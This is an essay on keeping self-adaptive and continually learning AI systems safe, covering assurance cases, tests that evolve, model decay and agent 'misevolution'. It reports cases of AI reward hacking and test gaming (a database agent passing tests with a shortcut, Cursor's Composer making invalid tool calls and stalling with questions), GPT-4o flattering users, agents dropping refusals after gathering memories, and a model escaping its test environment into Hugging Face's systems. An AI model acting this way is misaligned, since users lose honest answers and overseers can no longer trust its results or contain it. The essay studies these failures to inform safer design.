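Test results alone do not show that a system is fit for use. Engineers in safety-critical industries increasingly have to supply an assurance case, a structured argument from the evidence to the claim that the system is acceptably safe. For a self-adaptive system, an argument written on the day of release may describe a configuration that the system replaces within minutes. In *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues (2019) therefore call for people and the system to work together throughout the system's life, producing new evidence and fitting it into the argument.

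ENTRUST is a detailed method for doing this. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) divides it into seven stages, five before release and two at run time. Engineers first build models of the feedback loop and of the system it manages, leaving unknown quantities blank. They check the model of the loop and write an assurance case with gaps where evidence is still missing. They then assemble the software and put it into service. Whenever conditions change, the running system measures the unknown quantities, chooses a configuration and fills the gaps in the assurance case with the calculations that justify its choice.

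One of the two trial systems was a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors. It had to take at least 20 accurate measurements for every 10 metres it travelled, and its sensors could use no more than 120 joules over that distance. Among the configurations that met both limits, it had to choose the one with the best balance of energy and speed. If it found none within two seconds of a change, it had to stop. The evidence for its assurance case came from different periods:

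| Claim in the assurance case | When the evidence appears | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The platform runs the feedback loop correctly | Before release | A suite of tests |
| The feedback loop cannot get stuck | Before release | A check of every state in its model |
| The vehicle stops if it finds no suitable configuration in time | Before release | The same kind of check |
| The present configuration meets the measurement and energy limits | At run time | A probability model with the sensors' current rates |
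| No other suitable configuration has a lower cost | At run time | A comparison of the results for all configurations |

In one test, the third sensor slowed from four measurements a second to one. The vehicle had 147 possible configurations, combining seven sets of sensors with 21 speeds. The controller calculated the results for each, switched from the second and third sensors to the first and second, and raised the speed from 2.8 to 3.2 metres a second. If the vehicle had kept its original settings, it would have taken only 13 accurate measurements per 10 metres, or seven when two sensors slowed down at once.

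The researchers also ran 120 experiments with three to six sensors and random energy costs. The controller found a configuration that met the requirements whenever one existed, and otherwise stopped the vehicle. The other trial system, for trading currencies, chose among 64 combinations of outside services and skipped a trade if it could not find an acceptable one in time. The calculations took less than 1.5 seconds for the vehicle and less than two seconds for the trading system.

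These are good results for systems of that size. But the computing time grows exponentially, and the ENTRUST researchers considered this version suitable for at most hundreds of configurations. The larger sensor network that Gheibi and Weyns studied had 1,296. The ENTRUST researchers suggest faster calculation methods that might help. They also judged the quality of their own assurance cases, and said that ENTRUST would need evidence from industrial use before anyone took it to a regulator.

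Neither trial system learned in the sense under dispute. Each measured some quantities and put them into a model whose form people had fixed. The argument was fixed too, and only the evidence in it changed. ENTRUST is therefore closer to a pre-approved change plan than its term "dynamic" assurance case suggests. People approve the form of the argument once, and software fills it in as often as necessary. The system stores every completed version, so auditors can look back at why it made a particular change. Operators can insist on approving major changes.

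Rodrigues, Caldas and colleagues (2018), in *A Learning Approach to Enhance Assurances for Real-Time Self-Adaptive Systems*, use learning to help produce evidence. They designed a network of body sensors that had to detect a medical emergency within 250 milliseconds. Before building it, they verified its timing with a model checker. They then ran a simulated prototype and searched its records for conditions that put the timing at risk, such as particular combinations of active sensors and control settings. They used the conditions they found to suggest new adaptation rules. Engineers have to run the model checker again for any new rule, so the learning supplements the proof but does not replace it.

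### What a proof leaves out

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes two gaps that can make a system fail in use even after it passes a model checker. The written requirements can differ from what people want (the requirement gap), and the real environment can differ from the one engineers assumed (the model gap). A formal proof closes neither gap, because it shows only that the program meets the written requirements under the written assumptions.

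The main example is an AI agent that had to speed up a database. Its version was about six times as fast and passed every correctness test. The benchmark stored values that followed a predictable pattern, and the agent's program regenerated them on request instead of storing them. Nobody had written down that a database must keep whatever its users put in it (the requirement gap), and real users' data do not follow such a pattern (the model gap).

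Krentsel and colleagues think engineers can narrow these gaps but usually can't prove they have closed them, except in tightly bounded problems such as a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. For everything else, they propose a second loop around the usual cycle of programming and testing. The team keeps a numbered version of its assurance argument, which lists the evidence, the assumptions, the approved uses, the people responsible and the conditions that would invalidate the argument. When people reject something the released system does, the team works out whether the fault lies in the program, the requirements, the assumptions or the tests. It corrects the fault, reruns the tests and releases the new version gradually. For the database, this would mean adding the missing requirement and testing with unpredictable values.

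The proposal by Krentsel and colleagues draws on established practice in safety and security engineering. They support it with cases rather than a trial of the whole loop. In scenario coevolution, an evolutionary algorithm searches a predefined space for new tests, whereas in their proposal new tests come from events in the world and people's reactions to them.

The model gap may grow as language models do more of the engineering. Li and colleagues expect them to help build the models that self-adaptive systems reason with, and to translate plain descriptions into the formal languages that verification tools need. This would make methods like ENTRUST easier to use, because they depend on experts to write such models. But if a language model invents a property of the alarm service, the model checker will treat that property as part of D, and the resulting proof will look as valid as any other.

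### Blind spots that tests and system share

The most serious objection to tests that evolve with a system is that neither the tests nor the system can reveal what both leave out. Gabor and colleagues' robot illustrates the problem. The evolutionary algorithm that generates its tests can place four obstacles anywhere on the floor but cannot make them move, so no test will include a person walking across the factory, however long the robot and its tests develop together. The robot may become excellent at avoiding stationary obstacles, and everyone's confidence in it may rise, while its ability to avoid moving ones remains untested.

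Adding more checkers does not help if they all start from the same documents. Krentsel and colleagues make this point about AI agents that review other agents' programs, and about run-time monitors that agents generate from the written requirements. Their example is the July 2026 evaluation in which an OpenAI model got out of its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The evaluation wrongly assumed that the environment was isolated, and adding more cybersecurity tasks inside it would not have tested that assumption.

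Proponents of adaptive tests can reply that fixed tests have blind spots too, and keep them for longer. The shop's 500 original tests cover no more situations in their third year than they did on the first day. This is a fair reply to someone who would rely on those tests alone, but it doesn't show that an automatic search will find what the designers missed. The search certainly won't find the walking person unless somebody notices that people walk through factories and widens the search to include them.

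People also have to say what counts as correct. In scenario coevolution, the designers choose the goal and the fitness, and both the robot and its tests then develop in response. In the factory, training rewarded the average number of items finished, but the user cared only about runs in which the robot finished all five. The researchers sensibly trained on the first measure and judged the result by the second.

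A poorly chosen measure of success can do more damage when a program searches hard for ways to satisfy it. Krentsel and colleagues describe an optimiser that had to spread work evenly among the specialised parts of an AI model, known as experts. It improved its score by sending no work to some of them. A test generator that used the same score would not have flagged this as a fault. In their ENTRUST trials, Calinescu and colleagues assumed that the requirements were correct and left it to other methods to establish that.

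Advocates of changing tests can accept all of this. Krentsel and colleagues want people to keep authority over consequential judgements and delegate the routine ones. In their view, the definition of correct behaviour may change after release, but only because the people responsible for the system have changed their minds or discovered what they wanted. They would not be satisfied if a web shop's software relaxed its own half-second limit and then passed the revised test.

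### Checking the checker

Suppose the shop's developers install a program that keeps generating harder tests for the predictor. By June, the test program has changed too. The argument for freezing now applies to the test program, because the developers examined only its February version. They could add another program to check the tests, but if that program also learns, it will need a checker too.

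One reply is that developers can trust a test program more when it finds a failure than when it finds none. If it reports a day on which the predictor fails, they can run that day again and check, however the program found it. Gabor and colleagues make a related point in favour of evolving a list of layouts, which people can inspect more easily than a tester that is itself a neural network. If the test program finds nothing, the predictor may have become very good, or the test program may have become worse at finding failures.

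Keeping old scenarios helps with this, because a test program that must preserve every earlier demand cannot become easier unnoticed. ENTRUST stops the regress differently, by keeping its verification engine and the form of its argument fixed after release. People can examine these once, and only the measurements and results change. This works as long as the engine can calculate the property being checked. It can for a vehicle with a handful of sensors, but a neural network with thousands of weights has no ready-made Markov chain for the engine to analyze.

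Where calculation is impossible, developers have to rely on independent tests. Gabor and colleagues are enthusiastic about tests that evolve, but they want a system's final test to be as separate as possible from the evolving ones, with minimal overlap in data. They also recommend running several independent final tests. Krentsel and colleagues likewise want the last evaluation before release to use inputs that nobody used during development.

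Researchers have applied this rule to systems that coevolve. In *COvolve* (2026), language models write both the programs that control an agent and the environments that challenge it, each designed to defeat the other. The evaluation used standard environments from outside this contest, including a town in a driving simulator with sharper turns, narrower lanes and more pedestrian crossings than the training town. Independent tests can also expose errors that the usual ones miss. Krentsel and colleagues cite an audit of a well-known set of programming tasks, in which 7.8 per cent of the solutions that had counted as correct failed the original developers' tests.

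Gabor and colleagues admit that fully following their separation rule would mean duplicating many processes, and that independent data are usually scarce. Tests also lose their independence with use. If the developers keep adjusting the predictor until it passes a reserved set of days, those days have effectively become part of its training data.

This limits how fast a system can change and still have independent evidence behind it. The shop's predictor adjusts itself every ten minutes, or 144 times a day, while the shop gains only one new day of traffic. Its developers can run the evolving tests on all 144 versions, but they cannot test each one on a separate day of traffic that neither the predictor nor the test program has seen. Someone will have to choose the few versions that get independent tests.

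## Does a frozen system or a learning one do more harm over time?

Whether it makes sense to freeze a system or let it keep learning with most versions untested depends on how much damage frozen systems do as they age and how much untested versions do. Supporters of freezing have studied the damage from untested versions more closely than the damage from aging systems, and supporters of learning have done the reverse.

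*Position* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning systems should keep learning in use, and responds to the argument that policies should be fixed for safety. Because conditions keep changing, it argues, a fixed policy will "either degrade unsafely or require human intervention", and both carry risks. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that a model that was safe at release could drift into unsafe behaviour if a malicious user feeds it bad data or new training erases its safety training.

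Both can happen, so the answer depends on quantities. Suppose, to use invented numbers again, that the web shop's frozen predictor gets a little worse each day, and that every day since training adds two slow pages to the daily total. Over T days, the extra slow pages come to

g × T² ÷ 2

where g is the daily increase. With g = 2 and T = 90, that makes 8,100 in a quarter. A predictor that retrains itself every night avoids this decay, but some of its updates will be bad. Its extra slow pages come to about

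n × p × h × d

where n is the number of updates, p is the chance that an update is bad, h is the number of slow pages a bad update causes each day, and d is the number of days before someone notices and undoes it. With 90 updates, a 1 per cent chance of a bad one and 3,000 slow pages a day, the total is 5,400 if the shop's staff correct a fault in two days and 10,800 if they take four. The learning predictor does less harm than the frozen one only if they take less than three days.

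The developers could also release a new frozen version every month. That would cut the harm from decay to 2,700 slow pages, well below either of the other totals, provided their tests stop the bad versions. Researchers have measured the speed of decay fairly often. They know much less about how often updates go wrong in practice and how long the faults last.

### How fast fixed systems decay

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, took four standard kinds of forecasting model, including a linear regression and a neural network, and paired each with 32 sets of dated records. For each of the 128 pairs they simulated 20,000 releases. They trained the model on one year of data up to a random date, let it age for a random number of days, and tested it on data from the later date. They measured ageing as

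relative error = error at the later date ÷ error when new

using the mean squared error, so a value of 2 means that the error had doubled. They found degradation in 91 per cent of the pairs.

The 91 per cent figure rests mostly on two kinds of forecast, since fifteen of the 32 datasets record flight delays at American airports and eleven record share prices. It also combines mild and severe decline, and some of the hospital and weather models stayed about as accurate for several years. However, Vela and colleagues chose only records without sudden jumps, so the study leaves out the conditions in which a fixed model would be expected to do worst. The study is also old now, and it did not test language models.

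The findings about warning signs may matter more than the headline number. One neural network forecast well for a year and then broke down, while a linear regression on the same data stayed accurate, so drift alone can't explain the failure. With other models, typical forecasts stayed fairly good while the gap between the best and the worst widened. Methods like Gheibi and Weyns's lifelong layer could miss such failures because they retrain only when the records look unfamiliar.

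Vela and colleagues also found that, in a model of hospital waiting times, patients' age and gender could raise the forecast, lower it or have no effect, depending on when the researchers trained the model. A system that retrains itself every night could therefore stay accurate while changing which patients it treats unfairly, and a check on accuracy alone would not reveal the change.

Programs that never learned anything can also lose accuracy. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) tested CodeQL, a tool that searches source code for security flaws, on code from different years in the same C and C++ projects, with nearly equal numbers of vulnerable and repaired examples. The tool's 2024 release had a lower F1 score on the later code at every interval, by 0.03 for code one year apart and 0.16 for code nine years apart. F1 combines the share of flaws found with the share of warnings that are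 correct. Some of that code is older than the release, so the tool's ageing cannot explain the whole difference. Newer code may be harder to analyse.

Recent industrial studies support updating. In the Bosch maintenance study, continual learning cut cost-related indicators by more than 40 per cent. Continual learning means training a model on new data without starting again, while aiming to preserve what it learned before. It doesn't specify who decides when a new version goes into service. An engineer could approve each update, and most of the saving would remain if approval were quick. So although the result is good evidence against leaving a model unchanged for years, it only weakly supports letting the model change unsupervised.

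The method in *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) comes closer to learning in use. It estimates the measurements of semiconductor wafers from production data and adapts after every wafer. On two real datasets, it had the best average rank in a comparison with methods that learned only beforehand and methods that learned online. It adapts through two small added components while the main model stays stable. This limits how much a bad update can change, and it suggests that there are usually options between a fully frozen system and one that can change completely.

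### Forgetting and the loss of the ability to learn

A model that keeps learning can also decay. A neural network's knowledge is spread across all its weights, so training on new material overwrites some of the old. According to Transformer, the loss can be sudden, and there is some evidence that it affects larger language models more. To limit this loss, developers can mix old examples with the new ones. They can also use low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, although this works better for small updates than for large new skills.

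A shop's predictor that forgets Christmas traffic patterns is a nuisance. Forgetting becomes a safety problem when a language model loses its training to refuse dangerous requests, because its scores on ordinary tasks may keep rising and hide the loss.

Long training can also leave a network less able to learn, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. Some of its units stop responding to any input, and further training hardly changes them. Sutton wants to keep adding new units to prevent this. After some years, a system meant to learn for life could end up behaving much like a frozen one, stuck at a version that nobody had chosen or tested.

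Remedies for forgetting are improving. A 2026 paper listed by MCML, a machine-learning centre in Munich, uses the model itself in place of a store of old examples. It reports large gains on public datasets and on data from a precision-machining process at Bosch (a separate project from the maintenance study). *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for factory inspection systems that learn one task after another, gives reason for caution about such results. Performance depended on the structure of the task sequence as well as the detector's design, so a method that retains earlier tasks well on one production line may not do so on the next. *InCLAD* also warns that errors can accumulate if nobody monitors changes in production.

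*SoftModel* (2026) reports a result that contradicts the fear that a learning system will forget what it was taught. It taught the same material to a frozen network and to one that could keep growing, then exposed both to drift and to planned temptations to depart from that material. The growing network retained the material at least as long as the frozen one in all five runs, and more than twice as long in three. The other two were ties at the lowest value the test could record. Under the researchers' original measure, only two of the five runs favoured the growing network by the set margin. The result needs independent replication.

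### Misevolution

Accuracy studies can't show whether a system becomes more dangerous. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested this on AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out tasks. They call it misevolution when an agent's own learning leads to unintended harm, and they looked for it in the changes an agent may make to its memory, tools, workflow and model weights.

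To study changes in weights, Shao and colleagues looked at models that had trained themselves. In one method, a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. The training data contained nothing openly harmful, yet every model became less safe. The researchers repeated the training, testing two models every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually over 200 steps. An agent that had taught itself to operate a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

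Memory made one coding agent less safe without any change to its weights. The agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on a set of programming problems for three rounds and noted strategies that had helped. Shao and colleagues then asked it for malicious code while it could see those notes. It refused 54.4 per cent of these requests, down from 99.4 per cent before it had any notes.

The workflow experiment used a program that rearranged the steps of an agent's work and judged each arrangement by its success at ordinary coding. After 20 rounds, the best arrangement made three separate attempts and combined them. The combining step could pick the most detailed answer, which may be the most dangerous one when the request is malicious.

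| What changed | Malicious requests | Before learning | After learning | With a simple remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

One remedy was a short instruction telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. The other was a short instruction to pay attention to safety during the combining step. Neither restored the agent's original level of safety. For a model that had trained itself, extra safety training raised the share of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent.

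The tool experiments are harder to interpret. Agents built on eight leading models behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5 per cent of cases when they created a tool for one task and reused it on a more sensitive one. When Shao and colleagues offered agents outside programs with hidden malicious code, the best of six models refused only 7.28 per cent of them, or 69.0 per cent when asked to assess safety first. But this second test measures how well a model spots bad code, and a model that never learns would miss it just as often. A learning agent, however, keeps the bad tool and may use it again for months.

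One simulated customer-service agent in these experiments closely resembled the web shop's assistant that came to offer refunds to everyone. It kept a record of its conversations and ratings for 100 rounds and behaved acceptably at first. Between rounds 50 and 60 it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings. Its safety score collapsed at round 60. Each score came from only ten test questions, so the exact size of the fall means little, but the fall was so sudden that an inspector at round 50 would have found nothing wrong.

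In a larger test, Shao and colleagues wrote the memories by hand for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. None of the seven models acted against the interests of the user or the company without the memories, but with them the models did so in 71.8 per cent of cases on average. The rate was 51.4 per cent when the models were told to treat the memories only as references.

A benchmark like this measures how often a system fails when someone tries to make it fail. The resulting harm depends on who uses the system. A drop in refusals from 99 to 54 per cent may cause almost no harm in an office where nobody asks for malicious code, but a great deal in a service open to the public. The test used handwritten memories, so it doesn't show how often an agent would collect such memories by itself, and the companies have since replaced most of the models.

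Later work has nevertheless found the same effect. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents gather experience only from harmless tasks, on websites and in a simulated household. All seven models then carried out more harmful instructions on all three safety benchmarks. On one benchmark for web agents, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37 to 50 per cent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 17 to 23 per cent. In the online version, where memory kept growing, no model recovered its original level of safety.

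Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a longer prompt was distracting the model. They replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, and the rates stayed close to where they had begun (38 and 17 per cent for the same two models). They conclude that the content of the memories is responsible. Records of completed tasks push an agent towards acting and away from refusing, and retrieving more of them made the problem worse. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but also made agents refuse harmless requests.

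Attacks on agents in *MemEvoBench* (2026) also succeeded much less often when the researchers removed the evolved memory, and the overall pattern of risk persisted with a more realistic memory system. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes tests for memory and tool misevolution.

This evidence does not clearly favor freezing. In half of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the agent's memory was fixed before the safety tests began. Such an agent would count as frozen, yet it was still less safe than the same agent without a memory. Developers who let an agent gather experience in the laboratory and then freeze it would ship the same weakness, though they could find it before release if they tested the agent for safety with its memory included. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) makes the need for separate safety tests one of its main conclusions,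 because evidence that an agent has become more capable is not evidence that it is safe.

Memory can also help agents complete more tasks. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave agents with frozen weights 97 tasks, four times each. Without memory, an agent built on Mistral Large passed 6.4 per cent of attempts. Stored experience added 3.9 percentage points and stored instructions added 10.6. An operator who bans memory to avoid misevolution gives up such gains, and in some jobs a failed task does harm.

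### Two updates in public use

Laboratory tests can't show how long a fault lasts once people depend on a system. Two companies, at nearly opposite ends of the range between periodic release and continuous learning, have described updates that went wrong.

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

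People approved this update. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

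GPT-4o did not learn from its users as they typed. The sycophantic update was a periodic release of a frozen model, and human approval failed to stop it. Freezing made the repair easier because OpenAI could return to a known earlier version, and the worst of the fault lasted about four days. But a single approval sent the update to all of ChatGPT's users, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put their number at 500 million a week. If the model had instead learned separately from each user, a bad lesson would have spread less widely but might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

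Cursor, the code editor whose completion model Javed mentioned, now updates its coding agent in much the same way but much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle that can produce a new version of the agent, Composer, every five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from live sessions, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if there are no significant regressions. In a comparison on live users of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits remained in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent.

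The account does not mention a person approving each version. Approval depends on tests that people designed. This is close to what advocates of learning within pre-approved limits want, except that the company behind Composer set its own limits.

Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Discarded examples carried no penalty, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor's engineers fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Later, because part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. This would have sharply reduced how much code it edited if the engineers hadn't noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

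Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is easier to catch in live use, because real users are less forgiving than a benchmark and each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". That is plausible for faults that annoy people, such as unfinished coding work, which they soon notice. It is less plausible for flattery, because live feedback can be expected to reward faults that people enjoy. GPT-4o's testers liked the version that OpenAI had to withdraw, and their approval helped it get released.

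Keeping a model away from the public during training does not prevent the problem either, though it affects whether developers or users encounter it first. Cursor reports that training a later model, Composer 2.5, on large numbers of synthetic tasks also led to unexpected reward exploitation.

Frequent updates can make a fault harder to repair. OpenAI took about two days after full release to recognise the fault. At Cursor's fastest pace, engineers would have released nine or ten new versions in that time, each trained on people's responses to an earlier one. They could still restore an old version, but they would first have to identify the last good one.

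### The same system, frozen and learning

The GPT-4o and Composer cases involve different products, faults and users, so they can't show which policy is safer. To find out, researchers have to run versions of one system side by side, giving each version different permission to change.

Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *From General Agents to RCA Experts*, did this with OpsHarness, a collection of notes and tools that helps an AI agent find out why a large online service has failed. After a diagnosis, an engineer records whether it was right and what the true cause was. Software turns this feedback into proposed changes. Each proposal has to pass two checks in a sandbox:

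1. On the incidents it came from, the new version must improve accuracy or cost, with no loss of accuracy and no more than a small rise in cost.
2. On a separate set of past incidents, drawn afresh each time, it must do no worse than the current version.

Huang and colleagues ran three versions on the same incidents, in 12 successive windows and with four language models. By the last window, the version that never changed found the right cause in 43 per cent of incidents on average, the version that learned without the second check in 33 per cent, and the version with both checks in 83 per cent.

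The unchecked version improved at first, then stalled or got worse. With the weakest model, DeepSeek-V4, its accuracy fell from a peak of 40 per cent to zero. In one case, after several network failures, it began to give more weight to signs of network trouble. This helped with those incidents but led it to misdiagnose processor and memory faults that it had previously got right. The full system's checks rejected 37 per cent of all proposals.

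This is the clearest result so far for the middle position, because adding a check took the same learning process from worse than freezing to much better. The 83 per cent is probably too high. Each of the 12 windows held only about 40 incidents, and on later incidents kept out of the learning, the learning version scored 59.0 per cent against 41.4 for the frozen one. An engineer also supplied the right answer each time, which nobody could do promptly for a cancer test with a 30-month wait.

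The experiment doesn't show that the learning had to be autonomous, either. OpsHarness had one round of changes per window, 12 in all, and a person could have approved every one. Huang and colleagues did not test a version that engineers updated by hand. They also measured only accuracy and cost, not whether the agent became more likely to do something dangerous.

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) comes closer to a three-way comparison. It tests a safety monitor that predicts when a robot is about to fail at a task. One version of the monitor stayed frozen, one reset itself when it detected a change, and one kept refitting the last stage of its network. The continuously learning version ranked failing runs above successful ones better than the frozen version did in four of five simulated test suites, and better than the resetting version did in all five. On recorded runs of a real robot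 arm, it also beat the frozen version with every control model, and it did better than full retraining in exploratory comparisons.

These margins were sometimes small. On the main test suite, the confidence interval for the advantage over the frozen monitor reached zero, and no method was best on every suite. Better warnings should make a robot safer, but how well a monitor ranks failures is a measure of accuracy rather than harm. The study doesn't establish whether a learning monitor could eventually learn to ignore a rare and serious kind of accident.

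Retraining only when something looks wrong is a compromise between freezing a system and letting it learn continuously, but it can happen too late. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tests this policy on a system that is meant to be right in at least 95 per cent of the cases it accepts. Retraining is triggered when audits show a 99 per cent probability that accuracy has fallen below that level. Each window of 500 items supplied only about 25 audited cases, too few to reach that threshold quickly, so retraining came late when drift was doing damage. Checking the model again in every window worked better, though under two types of drift accuracy still fell short in 37 and 21 per cent of the windows. It also required people to label 302 and 572 of every 1,000 items, compared with 110 and 133 for the trigger. Much of the safety of any updating policy may come from the amount of human checking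 behind it.

Sometimes retraining is the wrong response. If a sensor breaks, a model that retrains on its readings will learn the sensor's errors. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) therefore compares the drawbacks of retraining, alerting someone, and returning to an earlier version of the model.

No published study appears to have compared frozen, periodically retrained and continuously learning versions of one system on both accuracy and safety. Studies more often resemble *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026), which compares the accuracy of a classifier trained once with that of one retrained on every new batch. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) points out that a model that never stops learning has no fixed version to test, which may partly explain the lack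 of fuller comparisons.

### A trial that could settle more of the dispute

A company with many similar sites could run the missing comparison. Suppose the web shop has 60 branches, gives each the same customer assistant, and randomly assigns the branches to four groups. In the first group, the assistant stays frozen for a year. In the second, people retrain, test and approve it every three months. In the third, it learns continuously with automatic checks, and in the fourth it learns continuously without them. The fourth version might have to be tested on simulated customers, because the experiments on misevolution are a good reason not to try it on real ones.

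All groups should get the same number of human labels and hours of engineers' time, or the trial would mainly measure which group had more help. Independent testers would send every assistant hidden questions each week, including requests it ought to refuse. They would count mistakes and record how serious each harmful act was and how long the shop took to notice and correct it. *G-CAST* (2026), a project on shopping agents that train themselves under supervision, has a useful rule for the accuracy tests. Every new version must answer questions from all the earlier periods as well as the latest, which shows what it has forgotten.

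If the assistants with quarterly releases made about as few mistakes as the continuous learners and did less harm, advocates of freezing would have a strong case for systems of this kind. That case would be hard to defend if customers' needs changed so quickly that the quarterly versions kept failing, while the checked learners kept refusing what they should refuse. The results might differ for a radio network or a power grid, so one trial wouldn't be enough.

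Rare disasters would remain difficult to study. When a system has run n times without a serious failure, engineers can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below

3 ÷ n

so ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 uses without a failure. That calculation assumes that the system stays the same throughout. For a frozen assistant it does, although the customers may change. For one that learns, the 30,000 uses are spread over hundreds or thousands of versions, and a clean record over the year is only indirect evidence about the version that will be answering customers tomorrow.

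## Do people lose their understanding of the system, and does it matter?

A year's trial of the shop's assistants would measure mistakes and harmful acts, but not whether anyone at the shop still understood the assistants. People can run a system successfully for years without being able to explain it. Critics of lifelong learning worry that when such a system fails in a new way, the people responsible for it won't know where to look for the cause.

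### Three kinds of comprehension

People who argue about understanding a system often have different abilities in mind. Someone who understands its structure can say what the parts are and how they work together. Someone who understands its behaviour can predict what it will do. Someone who understands its history can explain how it reached its current form, including why its developers rejected the alternatives.

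A person can have one of these abilities without the others. The shop's refunds manager may predict the assistant's offers very well and know nothing about language models. A developer who joined last week can read the rule that adds a server at 80 per cent load and see what it will do, but not know why the threshold is 80. If the checkout once crashed at 85, raising the threshold to save money would be a mistake, and she couldn't learn that from the code.

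Even on the day of release, developers understand a neural network's structure only in outline, because they can't trace its weights to requirements. A fair measure of how much understanding people lose when a network learns in use therefore compares it with the same network frozen. Comparing it with a program that people wrote line by line would count as lost some understanding that they never had.

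### How continued learning erodes comprehension

By that standard, online learning hardly affects what people know about the structure of the shop's predictor. The weights change, but the predictor still takes the same traffic data and returns a number of servers, so the developers' documents remain roughly correct.

People lose more of their understanding when a system rearranges its own parts. *Loosely-Structured Software* (Zhang et al., 2026) describes groups of AI agents whose structure forms while they run. At each step, the system selects text from a store of files (instructions, plans, skills, memories) and gives it to a language model. It chooses tools and other agents by the meaning of their descriptions, whereas an ordinary program has fixed calls in its code. It can also rewrite the files. An architecture diagram could show which connections are possible, but not which ones the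 system will make. Most of the files are in plain language, so anyone can read one. It is harder to understand how they combine, because the same file may serve as an instruction at one step and as material to analyse at the next.

The predictor's behaviour is harder to understand because it changes so quickly. It goes through 144 versions a day, and an engineer could study only a few of them. If each branch's predictor learns separately, an operator's experience in one branch is also a poor guide to the others.

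Nobody needs to study every version of a system if each is almost the same as the last, but small changes add up, and large ones can arrive suddenly. An operator watching Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent would have predicted its behavior correctly for a long time before its sudden collapse, and would probably have become less alert as a result.

The history of a learning system is in one way easier to recover than that of ordinary software, because a computer can log every update and the data behind it, whereas developers forget their reasons or leave the company. A run-time model also describes the current configuration, and the scenarios that Gabor and colleagues want to keep would record what earlier versions could do. But developers can learn only what changed and when from a log of 13,000 updates. Each update happened because it reduced the error on recent data, and someone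 still has to work out which combination of updates made the assistant grant so many refunds.

The computer scientist Peter Naur would have doubted that any log could replace a developer's knowledge. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads. With this theory, they can explain how the program relates to the part of the world it serves, justify each part of the program, and see how to meet a new demand. Naur thought that documents could not fully convey this theory.

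Naur gave the example of a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into machine instructions. A second team took it over to extend it for a slightly different language. They had the code, full documentation and advice from the original authors, but several times they still proposed additions that ignored facilities the design already had. The original authors spotted the problem at once each time and suggested simpler solutions within the existing structure. Years later, after other programmers had worked on the compiler without such guidance, Naur found the original structure still visible but ruined by their additions.

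If Naur was right, even the developers of a system that redesigns itself for years never have a theory of its later parts. But his evidence comes from a few projects in his own experience, and it concerns programs that people extend by hand. A learning system may not need anyone to have such a theory if it can extend itself well or explain itself to the people who have to step in.

### Sharing the design with the system

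In *Systems Engineering for Organic Computing*, Bellman, Landauer and Nelson (2008) rely on the system to explain itself. They accept that a self-organising system will help the human team develop it, but they insist that it must "always remain tethered to us" because, unlike an animal, it exists to serve people's purposes.

In this scheme, engineers stop trying to decide every characteristic of the system. They build in points where people can evaluate, guide or block what it does, and they negotiate with it about plans and goals. Negotiation is necessary because the developers and the system work from different information. The system may give too much weight to immediate costs, while its developers also have to consider the law, politics and long-term aims.

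Bellman and colleagues think that such a system will have to invent its own symbols for what it discovers and explain them to people. Suppose the shop's predictor comes to treat wet Thursdays before payday as a separate kind of day. Its developers can't discuss or overrule that category until they know it exists and what belongs to it. Bellman and colleagues also want the system to retain knowledge of its workings and purposes, since the original engineers probably won't be available for its whole life. This is a partial answer to Naur, because the system could hold the theory and teach it to each new generation of engineers.

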